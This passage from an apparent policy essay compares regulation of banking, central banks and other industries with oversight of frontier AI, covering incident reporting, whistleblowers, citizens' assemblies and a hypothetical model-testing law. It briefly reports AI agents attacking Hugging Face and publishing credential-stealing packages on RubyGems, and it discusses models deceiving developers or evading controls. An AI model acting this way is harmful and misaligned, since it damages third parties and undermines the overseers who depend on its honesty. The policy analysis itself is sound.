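Congress also weakened the act when it was getting little public attention. One provision would have made banks move some derivatives trading out of the parts that hold insured deposits. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill to repeal most of that provision. A similar repeal passed in December 2014, inside another large spending bill. A bipartisan 2018 law raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the collapse partly to weaker supervision.

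Other parts of the reform lasted, including higher capital requirements. The largest American banks had capital of about 5.5% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 and more than 12% by the end of 2016. These requirements may have held up better because journalists and investors can compare capital ratios from year to year, whereas only a specialist can tell whether an exemption has made a trading rule ineffective.

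Banks have also appealed to the public. After regulators proposed in 2023 to raise capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%, the industry ran television advertisements warning that loans would cost more. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a revision that would have cut the increase to 9%. The industry advertised even though few voters cared about bank capital, as the research on noisy firms and silent regulators would predict.

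Public anger in 2008 produced more control over banks than most critics of noisy politics would expect. But much of the anger had passed by the time the agencies wrote the rules. The part most vulnerable to reversal was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Republicans had opposed from the start. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped most of its work.

### Central banks

Central banks are the strongest example of durable delegation, and Majone's point about believable promises fits them well. Politicians would like cheap loans before an election, but the resulting inflation comes later.

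Britain's Labour Party won an election on May 1, 1997, and five days later its finance minister gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The party's manifesto had promised only vague reform of the Bank. Governments of both main parties have kept the arrangement for 29 years. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and the Bank decides how to reach it. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter.

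In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had had lower inflation since the 1950s, with no sign of slower growth. But countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to create an independent central bank, and the economist Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry could explain both the independence and the low inflation. Japan kept inflation fairly low in the 1980s although its finance ministry had considerable power over its central bank.

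The inflation of 2022 is evidence both for and against central bank independence. Prices rose by more than 9% in a year in the United States and by more than 10% in Britain and the euro area, and independent central bankers had been slow to respond. But they then took steps that few politicians would have taken. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates six times in the eight months before the 2022 midterm elections, from near zero to almost 4%. In Turkey, where the president had dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, officials cut rates while prices were rising, and inflation reached 85%.

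On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of some independent agencies from being fired at will (CBS News, *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). In a second ruling that day, it held that the president's power to fire members at will did not extend to the Federal Reserve's board (Bramwell, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Trump May Fire Heads of Independent Agencies*). So Congress probably cannot give a new AI regulator the Federal Reserve's kind of independence, even if both parties want to.

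### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear power | GM crops | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that matter most | Four main US reactor makers, dozens of utilities | A handful of seed companies | A few dozen giant banks, thousands of others | A handful of developers |
| Pace of change | Years to build a plant | Years to develop a crop | New products within months | New models every few months |
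| Agreed measure of success | Partial: accidents and radiation releases | None: safety is only part of the dispute | Inflation for central banks, capital ratios for supervisors | None |
| Event that many people felt | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | None from the crops themselves | The 2008 crisis | None so far |

Frontier AI resembles early nuclear power most closely in its politics. Officials in both cases feared that a rival country would win a race, and the American AI testing center, like the AEC, has to find dangers in an industry it also has to help. But reactors took years to build at a fixed site, so opponents had time to organize and a place to protest. If a developer released a new model every four months, eight more would appear during a 33-month review like those of the 1970s. A licensing system for AI would have to be much faster, which would leave outsiders less time to object.

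The disputes over AI and GM crops are alike in that better measurements will not settle them and Congress has tried to override state laws on both. Europe's solution for GM crops, letting each country refuse to grow them, would work badly for AI. A crop grown abroad does little harm to a country that keeps it out of its own fields, but a country that refused a dangerous AI model would still be exposed to a cyberattack or virus that someone abroad had created with it.

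Banking regulation is the closest parallel to AI regulation. European AI developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as banks calculated their own capital needs, and Northern Rock shows that this can fail even when a supervisor approves the calculations. AI bills would also leave many details to be settled after the vote. But AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio, so a legislature could not set a minimum and check each quarter whether companies met it. An AI regulator modeled on a central bank also could not count on bond investors to react within hours if a president interfered.

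No AI system has caused an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but public control of AI may not have to wait for one. Congress broke up the AEC more than four years before Three Mile Island, and European governments stopped approving GM crops without any accident involving them. In both cases, people had already lost trust in the officials who were telling them that the technology was safe. In banking, however, Congress acted only after a disaster.

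## Ways to combine expert oversight with control by voters

Elected politicians can overrule an agency or cut its budget, but only if they learn of a problem in time to act. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to hide its failed cooling test even from the congressional committee that supervised it.

### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to find problems in an agency's work. In "police patrol" oversight, they look for problems themselves, by holding regular hearings or sampling the agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to see what an agency is doing and to complain, and they step in when someone does. Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it patrolled so little, but McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was right to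 prefer alarms. Patrols take time and turn up many things that no voter minds, while answering a complaint helps someone who cares about the problem and may thank the legislator.

More recent work also suggests that Congress does more oversight than it appears to. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that its oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for the job.

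But alarms can be false. An AI company might call a rival's model dangerous just to delay it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, used a mathematical model to work out when legislators can learn from an alarm. It helps if the person raising it wants what the legislators want, has had to spend money or effort to do so, faces a penalty for lying, or knows that somebody may check the claim. Legislators learn nothing from an alarm if none of these conditions holds.

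Fines for false reports work better when an agency can test AI models itself, because a liar pays the fine only if caught. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by delaying a rival with a false report, and the fine is $100 million. If officials can check one report in ten, the expected fine is $10 million, so lying is profitable. If they can check half, the expected fine is $50 million, which is more than the company would gain. The agency's ability to test models therefore also makes other people's warnings more believable.

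### Why outsiders raise few alarms about AI

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can see what an unreleased model does, whereas neighbors can hear a data center and doctors notice a drug's side effects. Hugging Face knew in July 2026 that it had been attacked, but the public learned from OpenAI that OpenAI's models were responsible. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to European regulators, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026).

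Outsiders can at least notice when a company fails to publish something. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released models without the risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss of control, and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But the group could not have known if a published assessment had left out the worst finding.

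California's SB 53 is weak at detecting violations. A company that breaks its own safety framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois moved closer to routine checks in July 2026, when it became the only American state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Dunne (2026).

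### Making companies report incidents

A reporting law requires developers to tell the government about incidents. It costs the government little, but it works only if it defines an incident well. Under SB 53, developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Yet *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

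According to the Institute for Law & AI, two of the law's four kinds of incident count only if somebody has died or been injured, and a third requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the developer judges that the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The European definition has a similar gap because it was written for finished AI products, not the models inside them. The European Commission reads it as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but that reading does not bind the courts. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the Commission, although it may not have been legally required to.

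The institute would have developers report events that anyone can recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking a computer system on its own, whether or not harm follows. It would also give California power to investigate. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Better definitions may take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

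Publishing violations can also change companies' behavior. The economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named companies that had broken its rules. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then complied better, and he estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as about 210 extra inspections would have. The effect might be smaller for AI developers, who are few and used to bad press. SB 53 also limits what the public sees to an annual summary of incident reports.

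### Protecting people who speak up

Employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but they risk their careers by reporting them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. In about four-fifths of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job or much of their responsibility at work.

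SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, though Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the group. New York's law has no such protection, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Rewarding whistleblowers would also be harder than in health care, because a safety lapse that has hurt nobody leaves no stolen money to recover. Even a reward of 30% of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

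### Voting on the limit

British climate policy resembles Tucker's idea that legislators should set the limit and experts should apply it. An independent committee recommends limits on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, Parliament votes on them, and the committee reports every year on progress. Britain met its first three limits, though a recession and a pandemic helped. Voters can still elect a government that would repeal the law, as the Conservatives promised to do in October 2025.

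Legislators can also set a bad limit. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, at any dose. In 1977, after a study linked the sweetener saccharin to tumors in rats, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed banning it, as the law required. Consumers protested, and within months Congress took the decision back from the agency, suspending the ban for 18 months and requiring a warning label. It renewed the suspension repeatedly until scientists decided that the rat tumors were weak evidence of a risk to people.

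California may soon set limits for AI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November report recommended that the state set baseline standards, order emergency shutdowns and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. AEI argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that lawmakers should start with transparency. This objection applies more to writing a particular test into law than to voting on a level of risk, which need not change with each new model.

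### Expiry dates and overrides

Legislators have to vote again to keep a law that has an expiry date. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision the agency relied on was due to expire on June 1, 2015, so Congress could not keep it without a vote. The day after it lapsed, Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

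Expiry dates, however, favor whoever benefits when the law lapses. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, as its opponents wanted, because Congress did nothing. An AI testing law with an expiry date would give developers the same advantage. But if preemption had an expiry date, the companies would have to go back to Congress to keep state laws blocked. The first Obernolte–Trahan bill limited preemption to three years.

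The saccharin law was an override, and Congress has since made overrides easier. Under a 1996 act, a simple majority in each chamber can cancel a new federal rule if the president signs the resolution. Congress used this power once in the first 20 years and 16 times in 2017 and 2018, after the presidency had changed hands, mostly on party-line votes. So the power works best for undoing the previous government's rules. It doesn't help when an agency is too lax, because there is no rule to cancel.

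### Who pays the testers

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the clearest evidence on funding. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the real figures were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Under most current AI proposals, developers could still pick their own testers.

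The industry can fund expert oversight so long as it does not control who receives the money. If each of five developers paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the total would be ten times the American testing center's budget. But a steady income does not guarantee that an agency can keep working. Congress financed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's earnings so that banks' allies could not cut its budget every year. But in 2025 Congress lowered the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, and the administration stopped most of its work.

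### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to learn about a subject, discuss it and make recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss technical university held in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend. The organizers picked 40 by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views. The weighting helped correct for education, since 44% of those who answered had a university degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group.

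The 40 participants met for four days over two weekends. They heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues, and drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In an exit survey, 39 participants gave high marks for neutrality and, on average, viewed AI more favorably than before. The main expert speaker came from the center that organized the event, which might account for some of that shift.

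In the survey beforehand, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the proposals included testing the most capable models before release, although the participants did want limits on how much AI systems decide on their own. The organizers had asked about AI in general, and people mostly answered about work, schools and copyright, so an assembly on oversight of frontier AI would need a narrower question.

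According to Missions Publiques, Belgium held a panel on AI over three weekends during its 2024 presidency of the European Union. An Irish jury of 24 called for strong regulation of AI in health care, The Irish Times reported in *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a global assembly, independent of governments and developers, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance.

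Governments can ignore any of these bodies, so an assembly has more power when a binding vote follows. In 2017 an assembly of randomly chosen citizens recommended that Ireland relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

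### Ballot measures

The 2026 votes on data centers let people reject a building, but a ballot measure can also create an expert agency. In 2020, 56% of California voters approved Proposition 24, which set up a privacy regulator, guaranteed it at least $10 million a year and barred legislators from weakening the law. The regulator has since written rules on automated decisions about people, though it cut them back in 2025 after businesses and Governor Newsom objected. Companies can use ballot measures too. In the same election, Uber, Lyft and other firms spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them avoid treating their drivers as employees and passed with about 59% of the vote.

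### One design, step by step

Suppose a country passes a law on one danger, help with biological weapons. After the testing agency has explained what various limits would mean, legislators vote that no model may raise untrained people's success rate on a set of harmless stand-in tasks by more than 3 percentage points. The law has four other rules:

- The agency publishes every result, pass or fail, and sends it to the legislature's own auditors at the same time.
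- A developer cannot release a model that fails, but can demand a retest by a second team, which the agency chooses.
- Within 60 days of a second failure, both chambers vote on whether to raise the limit for all developers.
- If they do not vote, the limit stays and so does the block.

A fictional company, Larkfield, submits a model called Heron. In the first test, as in the earlier uplift example, 12 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 5 of 100 succeed without it. The difference of 7 percentage points is over the limit, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Larkfield correctly objects that the result could be chance. It also objects that the testers switched off Heron's safeguards, and the agency answers that someone who stole the model could do the same. Statistics cannot settle the dispute over safeguards, so the law should specify in advance which version of a model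 the agency tests.

The second team recruits 1,000 volunteers. Of the 500 with Heron, 60 succeed, compared with 25 of the 500 without it. The difference is again 7 points, but the whole interval, from 3.6 to 10.4, is now above the limit. The agency publishes both tests along with Larkfield's objections, and the 60 days begin.

The retest also keeps the number of votes down. If the agency tests 15 models a year for four dangers each, and a safe model fails one test in 20 by chance, the 60 tests would produce three false failures a year. Requiring a second, independent failure cuts that to about one every seven years.

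Legislators now have to decide whether Heron's benefits justify letting 12 in 100 untrained people succeed where 5 would have. If they raise the limit, it rises for Larkfield's rivals too, so they cannot favor one company. The most important choice in the design is the default. If legislators do nothing, Heron stays off the market until Larkfield retrains it or builds safeguards that pass.

| | Doing nothing keeps the block | Doing nothing lifts the block |
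|---|---|---|
| Who will demand a vote | The developer | Supporters of the limit, if they hear in time |
| Who bears the cost of silence | One company and its customers | Everyone, a little |
| How it fails | A poor test keeps a useful model off the market | A dangerous model comes out and nobody has decided that it should |

In the United States, raising the limit would take an ordinary law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to sign or veto the measure. A president could also interfere earlier by pressing an agency under presidential control to pass every model. Publishing all the results would make that easier to spot but would not prevent it.

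### Lobbying and party votes

Lobbyists know when to act if a vote is scheduled, and a fight over a blocked model could easily split the parties, as overrides of federal rules have. Without a vote, Larkfield would still lobby, but at the agency or the White House, where fewer people would notice.

The form of the vote can limit the damage. Between 1988 and 2005, independent commissions drew up five lists of American military bases to close. Congress could reject a whole list but not change it. Members fought hard for their local bases, but all five lists took effect because saving one base meant rejecting the whole list. A vote on a general AI limit with no amendments would use the same idea. It would work less well, because a limit on five companies would not have hundreds of districts supporting it, and all five companies might want it raised.

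### Reports that nobody reads

If few voters follow frontier AI, legislators may ignore even an alarming report. Requiring a response does not help much. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gave the government two months to reply, but ministers can reply that they disagree. A 1976 American law required both chambers of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency a president had declared, but Congress took no such vote for more than 40 years. The emergencies continued when Congress did nothing, so hardly anybody had a reason to complain.

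Heron's block also continues if Congress does nothing, but in this case a company loses money every day, so it will make sure that legislators have read the report. Low public attention therefore does less harm when inaction hurts a well-organized company than when it hurts the public a little.

The company might still avoid an open vote by asking for a short clause in a very large spending bill that would repeal the testing law or exempt certain models. Banks used the same tactic in 2014. The best protection would be people who read such bills closely and can raise an alarm, as the state attorneys general did over the 2025 moratorium. They would have a better chance of being heard if the agency had already published Heron's results.
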